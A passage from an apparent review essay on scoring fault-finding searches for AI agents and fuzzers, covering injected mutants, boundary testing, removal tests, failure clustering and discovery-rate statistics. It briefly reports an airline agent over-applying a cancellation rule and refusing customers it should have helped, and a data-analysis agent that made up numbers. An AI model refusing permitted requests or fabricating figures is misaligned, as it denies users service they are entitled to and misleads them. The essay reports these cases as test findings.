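The suites also differ greatly in size. On the customer-service team, the full suite has 13 messages, the task-completion suite has five and the random suite has about one. The table therefore doesn't compare four ways of choosing the same number of messages. Random selection killed about half as many mutants as the full suite with a tenth of the messages, and a random suite as large as the developer-style suite might have outperformed it.

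The lower scores for forbidden calls are more informative. Most of the killable mutants in that column have a restriction turned into a permission. In 116 of the 126 mutants of this kind, at least one message led an agent to make the forbidden call. A suite of only ordinary tasks triggers such calls by accident. The full suite does better because some of its messages directly request the forbidden action. A search for missing restrictions therefore has to include requests for actions that should be forbidden.

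The operator that removes a restriction had the lowest scores. Under the outcome criterion, the three smaller suites killed between 0.19 and 0.28 of these mutants. Kahani and Bagherzadeh attribute this to agents rarely using a forbidden tool on their own initiative, even after it becomes available. But under their definition of the operator, the tool stays unavailable because nobody has granted permission to use it, though another passage suggests that lifting a restriction can be enough to let the call through. None of the 126 mutants made a forbidden call, yet 100 of them counted as killable under the outcome criterion. The kills may reflect a change in how the system handles blocked calls, or random variation between runs. Either way, the low scores are poor evidence that tests miss dangerous permissions.

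### A search that sees only the conversation

The four suites select from a fixed pool of messages created by someone with access to the team's design. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests a search that has to discover an agent's behaviour by talking to it. The tester, AgentEval, can send messages and read replies but has no access to the agent's instructions, tools or database.

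AgentEval first holds 12 exploratory conversations (16 with the banking agent). A language model labels what the agent does at each turn, such as asking for confirmation or reporting a completed cancellation. The program links consecutive activities into a graph of the agent's workflow, then writes up to 50 tests for the activities in the graph. Each test replays the conversation up to one activity and does something awkward there, such as confirming a cancellation before the agent has asked. A separate model judges the result from the conversation alone.

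These tests target boundaries, which are points where the agent must check something before it goes on. Nobody has a complete list of an agent's boundaries, so Lin and colleagues use another language model as an auditor. It can read the agent's source code, policy, database and tool calls. For each valid test, it notes the workflow, the rule that the agent should enforce, the way the test tries to break it and the criteria for passing. It merges two tests only if all four match, ignoring differences in wording. The groups are the distinct boundaries, and

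duplicate rate = 1 − distinct boundaries ÷ valid boundary tests

One rule can therefore give several boundaries. A customer who confirms too early and one who withdraws at the last moment might both test the same confirmation rule, but they would count as separate boundaries.

Lin and colleagues ran AgentEval on four customer-service agents from a public benchmark, five times each. They also ran a version that received a written summary of the graph but did not have to write tests for particular activities. The table gives averages, with the planted faults in the last two columns.

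| Agent | Distinct boundaries | Without graph targets | Duplicate rate | Prompt-fault agents killed | Tool-fault agents killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0 | 41.0 | 0.07 | 6.4 of 8 | 4.8 of 8 |
| Retail | 42.6 | 35.6 | 0.10 | 7.8 of 8 | 3.4 of 8 |
| Telecom | 38.8 | 36.8 | 0.19 | 7.8 of 8 | 5.6 of 8 |
| Banking | 42.4 | 37.4 | 0.05 | 6.0 of 8 | 3.2 of 5 |

All the versions were limited to 50 tests and took about the same time, so this compares search methods much more fairly than suites of different sizes would. Without the graph targets, the search covered 2.0 to 7.0 fewer boundaries, and its duplicate rate rose for every agent except Telecom. With no graph at all, it covered 0.6 to 9.6 fewer boundaries than the full version. The smaller differences could easily be chance, since the counts typically varied by three to seven boundaries between repetitions.

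A search can cover a boundary without finding a fault there. In each repetition, AgentEval covered about 170 boundaries across the four agents. Over the five repetitions, the auditor classed 81 boundary-test runs as real failures, but a manual check confirmed only 43, an average of 8.6 per repetition. If the other 38 were false alarms, the false-alarm rate was roughly twice the 3% to 7% calculated from the auditor's labels. The confirmed failures came from native faults, as did the bugs that Quan and colleagues counted with AgenTest.

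The agents had few native faults, so Lin and colleagues planted more. They started with generated tests that they had checked by hand and the agent had passed. In one experiment, they planted each fault by editing a single reply in a conversation record so that it contained a wrong value or skipped a required check. The judge detected an average of 74.3 of these 89 faults. This measures how well the judge recognizes failures in a record, because nobody had to search for them.

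In the other experiment, they made agents with one fault each. For a prompt fault, they changed one policy rule involved in a test. For a tool fault, they altered one tool used in a test so that it returned or wrote wrong data. They then reran the tests related to the fault and counted the agent as killed if the judge returned a failure. On average, AgentEval killed 28.0 of the 32 agents with prompt faults and 17.0 of the 29 with tool faults.

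These kill rates estimate how often the tests notice a fault in behaviour they cover. They leave out the hardest part of a search, which is reaching the fault, because every fault was injected in a place that one of AgentEval's generated tests had already visited. The sample therefore could not include a fault in a workflow that AgentEval never discovered. To include such faults, builders would have to choose them from the source code or policy before the search starts.

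### Checking that a fault takes effect

The Retail agent with tool faults had the lowest kill rate, 3.4 of 8, for reasons that have little to do with the search. Sometimes the agent worked out the correct value from the rest of the conversation and ignored the tool's wrong one, so the judge passed the run. At other times it recognised the error and transferred the customer to a human, as its policy requires, and the judge marked the run inconclusive.

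Lin and colleagues describe both cases as limits of a judge that sees only the conversation. But a judge with full access might also find nothing wrong with what the agent did, because the agent coped with the broken tool. If it copes in every conversation, no search can find the fault, and if it copes only in some, the fault has a lower trigger rate than its builders intended.

Before scoring any search, builders can check whether each injected fault causes a failure in at least one conversation. Rehan (2026) did this in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* for four agents that handle customer support, data analysis, technical incidents and expense claims. A language model received the agent's prompt and one intended fault, such as skipping the identity check, and wrote a plausible faulty version of the prompt. A separate test, called an activation probe, then checked whether the fault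 appeared in the agent's behavior. The system dropped a fault after five unsuccessful attempts. About 87% of the intended faults passed this check.

In a benchmark, the probe also gives the builders an input that triggers the fault, which proves that a search could find it. However, a fault that fails five probes may just be hard to trigger. Rehan notes that leaving such faults out can make the tests look better than they are.

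The test suites for these agents killed between 86% and 100% of the remaining mutants, each of which had one intended fault. One survivor was a data-analysis agent that made up numbers, and another was an incident agent that skipped its written procedures. The scores come from only six or seven intended faults per agent. A language model wrote the tests from a specification that lists the intended faults, so the tests may have been aimed at those faults. A search under evaluation should not have that list.

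A planted fault can improve an agent. When Yadav deleted the 24-hour cancellation rule, the airline agent passed four more of the 13 hand-written tasks that involved the rule. The original agent had been applying the rule too broadly and refusing customers it should have helped. Deleting the rule removed that native fault along with the correct behaviour. Builders who checked only for a change in behaviour would have kept this mutant and might have counted the improvement as a defect when a search found it.

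### Several faults in one agent

All these studies of agent testing plant one fault per copy, so none of them measures whether a search gets stuck on an easy fault and misses the others. *POIROT* (2026) combines faults in its benchmark, BLAME, which injects them into otherwise normal sessions of two teams of agents, one for medical rehabilitation and one for trading. But the task is to diagnose a completed session, without searching for the inputs that cause failures, and a diagnosis counts as correct only if it identifies the exact set of faults.

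Putting several faults into one language-model agent takes only a few more edits, but the builders have to choose the combination carefully because one fault can make another impossible to find. Suppose they remove the triage agent's handoff to the FAQ agent and also let the FAQ agent change customers' seats. Customers can no longer reach the FAQ agent, so no search can find the second fault, and the highest possible discovery rate is one out of two.

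Two faults can also hide each other. Suppose the seat-booking agent has lost its tool, and the FAQ agent can change seats when it shouldn't. A customer who asks for a window seat may go from the seat-booking agent back to triage and then to the FAQ agent, which makes the change. The customer gets the seat, so an oracle that checks only the final booking would pass the conversation, even though both faults affected it. An oracle that also checks for forbidden calls would flag the FAQ agent, but a tester who fixed only that agent would leave customers unable to change their seats.

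## Tracing each failure to the fault that caused it

When an agent has several injected faults, the builders have to decide which of them caused each failure a search reports. They can give each fault a marker that fires when a run meets the fault's condition. They can remove one fault, rerun the agent from the same start, and see whether the failure goes away. Or someone can read the record of the run and judge what went wrong.

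Most of the evidence on markers and removal comes from fuzzing ordinary programs, where a faulty line of code is easier to identify than a fault in a neural network.

### Markers

Each of the 118 bugs that Hazimeh and colleagues put into the Magma benchmark has a marker just before the faulty code. One bug, in the image library libpng, divides by a number that depends on the picture's width. For one common type of colour picture, the program calculates this number by multiplying the width by three and adding one. If the width is 1,431,655,765 pixels, the result is one more than a 32-bit number can hold, so it wraps round to zero and the division fails. A marker for this bug only has to check whether the divisor is zero.

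A fuzzer *reaches* a bug when the program runs the faulty line. It *triggers* the bug when the marker's condition is also true, and *detects* it if a crash or a checking tool then reveals the problem. In 24-hour runs, seven fuzzers together reached 74 of the bugs and triggered 43. All seven reached one bug in the encryption library OpenSSL within about ten seconds, but took up to 20 hours on average to trigger it. A libpng bug can make the library give two different sizes for the same colour table. Standard tools can't detect this bug because nothing crashes and they have no rule that the sizes must match.

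When a marker never fires, it is unclear whether the bug is hard to trigger or impossible to trigger. Only 54 of the 118 bugs came with an input known to trigger them. *In the Magma chamber* (2025) describes a later method that reintroduces a bug only if there is an input that triggers it.

The log of the driving agent's wrapper is a marker of this kind. It shows when the braking override acted, but not whether the override caused the crash. On a long drive, both overrides may act several times without harm before the car hits a van for some other reason.

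Some faults in language-model agents involve no code that a marker could be attached to. If the builders delete an airline's 24-hour cancellation rule, no code runs when the agent should have applied it. They can still mark every conversation in which the rule would have applied, for example by comparing the booking and request times, but this shows only that the missing rule was relevant.

Markers can also interfere with a search. Many fuzzers look for inputs that make a program take new branches, so a marker written as an ordinary branch would lead them towards the bug. Hazimeh and colleagues wrote their markers to execute the same instructions whether or not the condition holds. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for the software inside devices, keeps the fuzzer separate from the part that identifies bugs. Executing markers can also take up much of a fuzzer's time, about 43% in an older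 benchmark with 2,136 planted bugs in one small program.

Builders have to maintain their faults and markers when the system changes. Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026) report in *The Impact of Magma* that code changes had made 57 of the benchmark's 138 bugs unusable by the time they updated it in 2025. They repaired most and retired 11, leaving 127. In new 24-hour tests, three fuzzers reached 77 of these and triggered 43. Faults in agents probably need this upkeep more often, since a retrained policy may never enter the region where an override acts.

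### Crash signatures

Without markers, people who fuzz a program usually sort its crashes by signature. The fuzzer AFL uses coverage profiles, which record the branches a program took, and counts a crash as unique if its profile is new in certain ways. Others use a stack hash, a short code for the last few function calls active at the crash.

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees and colleagues measured how well both signatures count bugs in cxxfilt, a small program that makes the encoded names in compiled C++ code readable. They fuzzed an old version, most of whose bugs the developers had since fixed, and collected 57,142 crashing inputs. They then built 812 versions of the program, one for each relevant change to its code, and ran every input on every version. They attributed each input to the bug fixed in the version where it stopped causing a crash. They inspected these fixes by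 hand and split one batch of changes into five separate fixes.

Nine bugs accounted for almost all the crashes. Counting by coverage profile gave 57,044 unique crashes, over 6,000 per bug. Counting by stack hash was much more accurate but still gave 595, about 66 per bug. The table shows six of the nine bugs.

| Bug | Crashing inputs | Different stack hashes | Hashes that also occur with another bug |
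|---|---|---|---|
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
| D | 12,672 | 159 | 40 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 11 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 232 | 15 | 14 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Someone who counted hashes would have reported hundreds of bugs and could still have missed bug G. Both of its hashes also occur with other bugs, so a tester who kept one crash per hash might have discarded the only two inputs that revealed it. About 16% of all hashes belonged to more than one bug.

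Stack hashing can count one bug as several, or several bugs as one, because a crash often happens some way from its cause. Suppose one function corrupts a piece of text and the program crashes two calls later, when another function prints it. If the hash covers five calls, the same bug gets a different hash for each route into the faulty function. If it covers only two, any other bug that corrupts the text before printing gets the same hash.

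*Chaff Bugs* (2018) planted 1,000 bugs in the audio library libFLAC, and AFL overcounted them, reporting 1,275 unique crashes. The paper suggests that the excess may come from the half of the bugs that damage the program's memory records, because these crash the program only later, when it next allocates or frees memory.

Miscounting can also change a comparison between searches. AFLFast, a variant of AFL, found far more unique crashes in cxxfilt than AFL did (*p* = 10⁻¹⁰), but only slightly more bugs per run (*p* = 0.066). Every run of either fuzzer found bugs B, D and E, and no run found all nine. The runs therefore differed only in which of the rarer bugs they found, and those bugs add little to a crash count.

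### Removing a fault and running again

Klees and colleagues used the developers' repairs as a removal test. This approach is weak because repairs accumulate from one version to the next. If a crash needs two bugs at once, it stops at the earlier repair, and if either bug is enough, it stops only at the later one. In both cases, the crash is attributed to only one of the bugs. A change can also stop a crash by accident, for instance by moving data in memory. For four inputs, the researchers could not see why the change that stopped the crash should have fixed anything.

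Builders who injected the faults themselves can remove them in any combination. With two faults, A and B, they rerun the failing test on three more versions of the agent:

| A removed | B removed | Both removed | Cause of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Passes | A |
| Fails | Passes | Passes | B |
| Passes | Passes | Passes | A and B together, since both were needed |
| Fails | Fails | Passes | A or B, since either was enough |
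| Fails | Fails | Fails | A native fault is enough |

A crash can require both faults. Suppose the braking override carries the car a little way into a wet junction, next to a cyclist, and the other override then makes the car finish its turn and hit the cyclist. Without the braking fault, the car would have stopped before the junction, and without the cyclist fault it would have waited for the cyclist to pass. A developer could prevent this crash by repairing either fault and might never learn about the other, so counting both as found would be generous.

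When an agent has two faults, either one may be enough to cause a failure. Suppose the builders of an airline agent have deleted the rule that allows cancellation within 24 hours and have also removed the cancelling tool. A customer who booked this morning asks to cancel. The request succeeds only if both the rule and the tool are restored. With just the tool, the agent refuses because it doesn't know the rule, and with just the rule, it agrees but has no way to cancel the booking.

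The table omits three combinations, in which the agent passes with one of the faults removed but fails with both removed. In these, then, an injected fault was preventing a native failure, much as deleting the cancellation rule made Yadav's agent stop refusing customers it should have helped.

The number of combinations doubles with each fault, so an agent with ten faults has 1,024 versions. But builders only need to test the faults whose markers fired during the run, so if two fired, three reruns are enough.

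Görz and colleagues used a related shortcut for their combined mutations. When a crashing input had touched more than one mutation, they ran it on separate programs with one mutation each to test whether each mutation could cause the crash by itself. A crash that needs two mutations together would not occur in any of these programs, so builders who want to find such interactions also have to remove faults from the full set. The researchers also ran each crashing input on the original program and required it to finish without an error, which excludes native faults.

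The builders can usually replay the same weather and traffic for a simulated car, so one rerun per version may be enough, but they have to run each version of a language-model agent several times. If the failure occurs in every run with the fault and in none without it, three runs of each version give a two-sided *p*-value of 0.10 by Fisher's exact test, and five of each give 0.008. These counts should exclude the run that the search reported, which the builders are examining only because it failed.

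### Masking

A removal test can give the wrong answer if the builders record only whether each run passes. Suppose a car crashes on a wet road at the first junction, with a cyclist waiting at the second. With the braking fault removed, the car gets through the first junction and hits the cyclist. With the cyclist fault removed, it still crashes at the first junction. With both removed, it arrives safely. The cyclist fault had nothing to do with the crash that the search found, because the braking fault masked it by ending the run at the first junction. But by the table, these results would mean that either fault was enough to cause the failure.

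The builders therefore have to check whether the *same* failure happens again, at about the same point and in the same way. In this example, they should credit the search with only the braking fault. Someone who repaired the brakes and repeated the drive would find the cyclist fault, but the search hasn't done that.

How much masking matters depends on which drives a search selects. If 1 in 100 random drives ends in a braking crash, masking removes at most about 1% of random testing's opportunities to find other faults. A search that has learned to select fast drives on wet roads might crash at the first junction in nine drives out of ten, leaving only one in ten to test the second junction.

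One bug can also set off another. Hazimeh and colleagues describe a function that copies text into a space for 16 characters, then divides by the text's length, which is stored right after that space. The function has two bugs, because it doesn't limit the length of the copy and doesn't check for a zero length before dividing. If the text is exactly 16 characters, the copy writes an extra zero over the stored length, and the program divides by zero even though the text wasn't empty. A stack hash would point to the division. A removal test would show that this crash needed both bugs, because either limiting the copy or checking for zero would prevent it.

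Magma ignores every marker after the first one that fires, so it credits only the first bug. Hazimeh and colleagues reason that a program is in an undefined state once a bug has acted, so nothing it records afterwards is reliable. That makes sense for corrupted memory, but would work badly for the driving agent. If a braking override fired harmlessly in the first minute and another fault caused a crash with a cyclist in the fifth, Magma's rule would attribute the crash to the override. For agents, it seems better to log every marker and then use removal tests to identify which fault caused the failure.

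### Faults that builders cannot remove cleanly

Removing a wrapper leaves the original policy unchanged. A fault from training is spread through the network's weights, so the builders can't delete it. They can retrain the agent without the fault, but this changes the policy everywhere. If the new lander no longer tips over on a steep slope, that may be because the discount factor was corrected or because this lander happens to approach from the other side. The original and its mutant diverge even when they share a random seed, as Thomas and colleagues' pairs of agents did.

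Training many agents both ways gives a partial answer. Suppose that, from one starting situation, six of ten agents with the fault fail and one of ten without it fails. If the fault never prevents a failure, then it accounts for about

(0.6 − 0.1) ÷ 0.6 = 83%

of the failures among the faulty agents. But this figure describes a way of training. It can't settle whether the one lander that the search tested would have crashed anyway, and with only ten agents of each kind the estimate is rough.

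If the fault has a known trigger, the builders can remove the trigger instead. For example, if an agent has learned to walk into lava arranged in a cross, the builders can rerun it in the same layout with the lava squares rearranged. If it now reaches the goal, the cross probably caused the failure. This test is less exact than removing a wrapper because moving the lava may also open an easier route, so the builders should try several arrangements.

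### Judging from the record

When nobody can rerun the agent, investigators have to infer the cause of a failure from the record of what the agent did. *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2026) defines this problem for trained policies and provides data for working on it.

The diagnosis starts with the policy, a simulator and a sequence of observed states. A consistency function scores, from 0 to 1, how likely those observations are if the agent followed its policy and every action worked normally. If the score is at or below a chosen threshold, the diagnosis must identify the faulty part, which might be one type of action or one action in one state. Some methods use only a description of how each part should behave, while others also use a description of how it behaves when it fails.

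Diagnosis is simplest when the policy and the environment are both deterministic. Suppose a taxi's policy chooses to go north and the simulator predicts the square to the north, but the record shows the taxi one square to the east. The action must have failed at that step. In a random environment, a single odd move may be due to chance, so the diagnosis has to weigh many steps together. Natan and colleagues expect the problem to be harder still if the fault comes and goes or if some states are missing from the record.

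The paper's benchmark has 63,000 recorded runs in seven environments, including CartPole, Taxi and the Atari games Pong and Breakout. In each run, one known fault replaces some of the policy's actions with others, either at every step or with a set probability, for up to 200 steps. The records contain every state, and researchers can hide some states to make the task harder. The paper doesn't test any diagnosis method on these runs.

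These faults lie in how the agent carries out its actions, like a steering motor that turns the wrong way, so the policy can serve as the standard for correct behaviour. If the policy itself is faulty, the check finds nothing wrong, because a car that fails to brake matches a policy that decided not to brake. For a fault injected with a wrapper, the builders can compare the record with the original policy and look for the first step where that policy would have acted differently. A trained-in fault has no such standard, because a retrained policy may differ from the original at many harmless steps. Each run in the benchmark has only one fault, so the benchmark can't show how well a method separates two.

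For language-model agents, the judge is often another model, and its verdicts need checking. People confirmed only about half of the failures that Lin and colleagues' auditor reported. A benchmark with removable faults could be used to check the judge. The builders would use removal tests to trace a set of failures to their faults, give the judge only the records and a list of possible faults, and count how often its answers match the test results.

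### Clustering as a substitute

The other option is to group similar failures and treat each group as one cause. Two methods for image networks, HUDD and SAFE, group the images that a network gets wrong so that an engineer can inspect a few from each group and work out what they share. HUDD compares heatmaps of how much each neuron contributed to the network's answer. SAFE compares features of the images, extracted by a separate network trained on a large general collection.

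Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, compared 99 variations on these methods. Each combined one of 11 ways of describing an image, one of three options for simplifying the description (including leaving it unchanged) and one of three clustering algorithms. They tested the variations on six networks for cars, for tasks such as detecting a driver's gaze, predicting the steering angle and recognising an unattended child.

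The researchers injected causes of failure by taking images that a network had handled correctly and adding blur, noise, darkness, a face mask or one of five other changes to make the network fail on them. Each of the six networks got between four and eight of these causes, for a total of 29. The researchers also included some native failures, as any real collection would.

Their two measures were:

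purity of a cluster = images with its most common injected cause ÷ all images in the cluster

coverage = injected causes that make up at least 90% of some cluster ÷ all injected causes

The table gives averages over the six networks for a few of the 99 variations. UMAP reduces each description to two numbers while keeping similar images close together. DBSCAN finds dense groups of any shape, whereas K-means tends to form compact, rounded ones.

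| Image description | Simplified with | Clustering | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General network (Inception-V3) | UMAP | DBSCAN | 90.7% | 100% |
| General network (VGG-16) | UMAP | DBSCAN | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| General network (ResNet-50) | UMAP | DBSCAN | 94.9% | 93.3% |
| HUDD heatmaps | UMAP | DBSCAN | 63.1% | 76.7% |
| HUDD heatmaps | Nothing | K-means | 51.6% | 7.5% |

The last two rows use the same heatmaps, so the choice of simplification and clustering alone changed coverage tenfold. Heatmaps may have done worse than general features because blur, noise and darkness affect the whole picture, while a heatmap mainly shows which parts influenced the answer. Retraining the general networks on each task's images greatly reduced coverage, and many of those variations covered no causes. Attaoui and colleagues think the networks lost the features that would have revealed the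 injected changes.

The best variations found nearly every cause, but they split the causes across many clusters. The one with 100% coverage produced 161 clusters for 29 causes, an average of between five and six per cause. (In SpotCheck, merging planted regions was the more common problem.) VGG-16 with UMAP and K-means produced only 24 clusters, but it missed five of the causes according to one of the paper's tables and nine according to another. An engineer can put up with several clusters that show blurred faces, but counting clusters would give a badly wrong estimate of the number of faults.

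Neither measure penalises splitting, so a method that put every image in its own cluster would score 100% on both. SpotCheck's recall rule prevents this by requiring the groups for a region to contain at least 80% of it.

Clustering also worked less well for rare causes. In further tests, Attaoui and colleagues varied how many images each cause had and called a cause infrequent if it accounted for less than 18% of the failures. The VGG-16 variation with DBSCAN covered all the frequent causes and 85% of the infrequent ones. A variation with K-means covered 77% and 34%. No variation did well on causes behind less than 5% of the failures. A cluster count could easily leave out a bug as rare as bug G in cxxfilt, which accounted for 2 of about 57,000 crashes.

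For three of the networks, the researchers could also guess at native causes from the simulator's settings, such as a gaze angle close to the border between two categories. The VGG-16 variation with DBSCAN covered all of these causes, with 87% purity, although a cause only had to be the most common one in a cluster to count as covered.

However, these "causes" are properties of the images, and the networks were never altered. A network might fail on blurred and dark images for the same reason, perhaps because it was trained only on clear ones, and retraining it on poor images might fix both failures. One fault, in the sense used for agents, could therefore account for several of the 29 causes.

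Attaoui and colleagues left tests of complete driving systems to future work. Agents are likely to be harder, because a run can end far from where its fault acted. Builders of an injected-fault benchmark could measure how much harder by attributing failures to faults with markers and removal tests, then clustering the runs without using those attributions. They would count how many clusters each fault produces and how many faults share each cluster. These results would also help interpret the cluster counts in fuzzing studies of trained policies.

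## Scoring a search by the faults it finds

After tracing every failure to its fault, the builders can score a search by how many known faults it found. This score depends heavily on how long the search ran and how rare the faults are, as a small constructed example shows.

### Five faults and random testing

Suppose an agent has five injected faults, A to E, and no native ones. Their trigger rates are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, and each test triggers at most one of them. A random test then fails with probability 0.11111, the sum of the five rates, so *n* tests produce 0.11111 × *n* failures on average.

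The number of faults found grows much more slowly. Adding up the chance that *n* tests find each fault, given its trigger rate *p*, gives

expected faults found = sum over the faults of [1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*]

For 1,000 tests, the five terms are about 1.00, 1.00, 0.63, 0.10 and 0.01, which add up to 2.7.

| Random tests | Expected failures | Expected faults found | Discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
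| 100 | 11 | 1.7 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 111 | 2.7 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 1,111 | 3.7 | 75% |
| 100,000 | 11,111 | 4.6 | 93% |

Running ten times as many tests produces ten times as many failures but finds only about one more fault. Of the 1,111 failures from 10,000 tests, about 1,000 come from fault A, 100 from B, 10 from C and one from D.

The effective number of faults measures how repetitive these failures are. If *s* is a fault's share of the failures, then

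effective number = exp(−sum over the faults of *s* ln *s*)

The effective number of faults is the exponential of the entropy of the faults' shares of the failures. It equals five if five faults cause equally many failures. Here the expected shares are about 90%, 9%, 0.9%, 0.09% and 0.009%, so the effective number is 1.4.

The effective number would make a bad main score because it doesn't reward finding more faults. A million random tests would almost certainly find all five faults but still score about 1.4, while a search that found only A and B, once each, would score 2.0.

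### How two searches can swap places

Another search runs 100 random tests on the same agent, then uses its other 900 tests to try small variations of the failures it has found. Suppose half of these variations fail, always because of the same fault as the original failure.

| Search, 1,000 tests | Expected failures | Expected faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits its failures | 461 | 1.7 |
| Random testing | 111 | 2.7 |

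The exploiting search finds four times as many failures and one fault fewer.

A search gains little over random testing just by avoiding repeats, because only 11% of random tests trigger A or B. A search that recognised all these tests in advance, and skipped them once it had found the fault they trigger, would have about 12% more tests for the other faults and would find 2.8 faults instead of 2.7. To do much better, it has to make the rare faults more likely to appear. If it made C, D and E ten times as likely per test, it would find 3.7 faults, as many as random testing finds in 10,000 tests. So the case for quality-diversity search depends much more on whether looking for unusual behaviour leads to rare faults than on whether it produces fewer duplicates.

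### Budgets and discovery curves

A discovery rate is hard to interpret without the search's budget, and measuring that budget in runs rather than hours can change the result. Luo, Herrera and colleagues (2024), in *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit*, compared 13 ways for a fuzzer of ordinary software to choose which stored input to alter next. They tested each on Magma's programs in ten 72-hour trials. TortoiseFuzz found no bugs in the database program sqlite3, where it tried only 58 inputs per second, while the researchers' own method, T-Scheduler, tried more than 450. Comparing the methods over an equal number of runs, with one input per run, would have hidden this slowness. But comparing them over equal time doesn't show whether TortoiseFuzz also chose its inputs badly, so it's better to report both comparisons.

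The ranking can also depend on how long the search runs. In Hazimeh and colleagues' tests, the fuzzer honggfuzz triggered bugs faster than the other fuzzers during 24-hour runs. In seven-day runs, another fuzzer, MOPT-AFL, triggered 11 more bugs after the first day, none of which honggfuzz triggered, and finished as the most successful fuzzer. A curve of faults found against time shows this kind of change in ranking, which a single discovery rate would miss.

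Builders need to log each first find when it happens to draw the curve accurately. Luo and colleagues measured code coverage every 15 minutes and summarised its growth by the area under the curve. On some programs, every fuzzer had reached its plateau before the first measurement, which made the areas inaccurate. An easy fault that every search finds in the first minute would cause the same problem if finds were logged only at intervals.

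### When a run never finds the fault

The time to first find is hard to average because some runs never find the fault. Suppose ten runs of a search each have 24 hours to find one fault. Five find it, after 2, 5, 9, 14 and 20 hours. One stops after 10 hours because the simulator fails, and four run the full 24 hours without finding it. The average of the five successes is 10 hours, but this leaves out the five runs that did not find the fault. By that measure, a search that found the fault after an hour in one run and missed it in nine others would look ten times as fast.

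Statisticians call the five unsuccessful times censored. The builders know only that the broken run would have needed more than 10 hours and that the other four would have needed more than 24. The Kaplan–Meier estimator uses this partial information to estimate the probability that the fault is still unfound at time *t*:

*S*(*t*) = product, over each find time up to *t*, of (1 − finds at that time ÷ runs still searching just before it)

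After the first three finds, *S* is 0.7. The broken run then leaves the calculation, so six runs are still searching when the next find comes at 14 hours. That find lowers *S* to 0.7 × 5/6 = 0.58, and the last find lowers it to 0.58 × 4/5 = 0.47. The estimated chance of missing the fault in 24 hours is therefore 47%. Counting the broken run as a miss would give 50%, and leaving it out entirely would give 44%.

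Hazimeh and colleagues drew such curves for the bugs in Magma. Luo and colleagues also used the restricted mean survival time, which is the area under the curve up to the time limit. In the example, this mean is 16.8 hours, a much fairer figure than 10. To compare two searches on the same fault, they used the log-rank test, which checks whether one search finds the fault earlier than expected if both were equally fast.

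The time a search takes to find each fault can reveal a strength that its total does not show. K-Scheduler, which favours inputs that could lead to unexplored code, had the lowest total in Luo and colleagues' comparison, partly because it could not run on two of the programs. But it found one bug in the image library libtiff in 3.3 hours on average, while the three versions of T-Scheduler took between 14 and 34 hours.

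### Variation between runs

In the five-fault example, 1,000 random tests find exactly two faults about 33% of the time, three about 60% of the time, and more than three about 7% of the time. Two runs that differ only in their random seed therefore find different numbers of faults slightly more than half the time. If one search finds three faults and another finds two, in a single run each, that is very weak evidence that the first search is better.

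Hazimeh and colleagues ran each fuzzer ten times on each program and compared the bug counts with the Mann–Whitney test, a test of whether one group of results tends to rank above another. Four of the seven fuzzers had slightly different averages but performed similarly on most programs.

Researchers also have to decide whether to average the runs or pool them. Ten runs of 1,000 random tests amount to one run of 10,000, so together they find 3.7 faults, while the average run finds 2.7. A pooled figure is fine if researchers report the total test budget with it.

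Luo and colleagues reported both kinds of figure. The table gives their results for four of the 13 methods. Explore and COE are settings of the fuzzer AFL++, and Sample is a version of T-Scheduler. Luo and colleagues appear to count the same bug in two test programs as two bugs, which would make 78 bugs in total.

| Method | Finds, summed over ten runs | Found in at least one run | Fastest to find | Never found | Consistency |
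|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 454 | 63 | 11 | 15 | 0.72 |
| COE | 459 | 65 | 4 | 13 | 0.71 |
| Sample | 477 | 65 | 11 | 13 | 0.73 |
| TortoiseFuzz | 238 | 29 | 3 | 49 | 0.82 |

Consistency is the first column divided by the second and by ten, which gives the average share of runs in which a method finds a bug that it found at least once. TortoiseFuzz had the highest consistency of all 13 methods but missed 49 of the 78 bugs. A search can be consistent because it finds only easy bugs, so consistency should be reported with the discovery rate. The order of COE and Explore also depends on the measure, since COE found two more bugs but Explore was the fastest on 11 bugs and COE on only four.

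### Duplicates, false reports and rare faults

Duplicates take up a developer's time even when they don't lower the discovery rate. In a long, randomly ordered list of failures from the five-fault agent, a developer would open ten on average before reaching one that A didn't cause, and 111 before reaching one from C. Builders should therefore report how many failures each fault produced. The effective number of faults can summarise these counts.

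False reports are harder to score. A report that matches no injected fault may point to a native fault or be a mistake, as with Plumb and colleagues' photographs, so somebody has to inspect these reports and count the two kinds separately. In Magma, Hazimeh and colleagues leave crashes from unlisted bugs out of the scores, but investigate them and add the bugs to the benchmark for other fuzzers to find. For agents, it would be safest to wait until the next comparison to add a native fault, since adding it at once would favour the search that found it.

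Builders should also break the discovery rate down by trigger rate. On the five-fault agent, 1,000 random tests almost always find A and B, find C 63% of the time, and rarely find D or E. Finding A and B therefore shows only that a new search works at all. In the 24-hour Magma runs, all seven fuzzers consistently found the same 17 bugs, and Hazimeh and colleagues suggest using these to check that a new fuzzer hasn't got worse. Of the 43 bugs that at least one fuzzer triggered, 19 took more than 20 hours on average, and differences in search ability are much more likely to show on these harder bugs.

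### What the percentage is a percentage of

The discovery rate depends on the builders' list of faults as well as on the search. If they added five more faults as common as A, 1,000 random tests would find 77% of the ten faults. If they added five as rare as E instead, the same tests would find 28%. The search is the same in both cases, so discovery rates from benchmarks with different faults are not comparable.

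Faults that nobody has triggered make it even harder to choose a denominator. The best fuzzer in the 24-hour Magma runs triggered at most 37 bugs. That is 31% of the 118 bugs in the benchmark, 69% of the 54 known to be triggerable, or 86% of the 43 that at least one fuzzer triggered. The 69% figure is the most useful, because the 118 may include bugs that no input can trigger, and the 43 depends on which fuzzers took part. Activation probes avoid much of this problem for injected faults.

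The list can also contain the same problem several times. A redundant mutant is one that a test always kills whenever it kills some other mutant. Suppose a benchmark has five copies of a driving agent. Three crash at every wet junction above a certain speed (40, 50 or 60 km/h), one hits cyclists when turning, and one leaves the road on sharp bends. A kill matrix shows which tests kill which copies:

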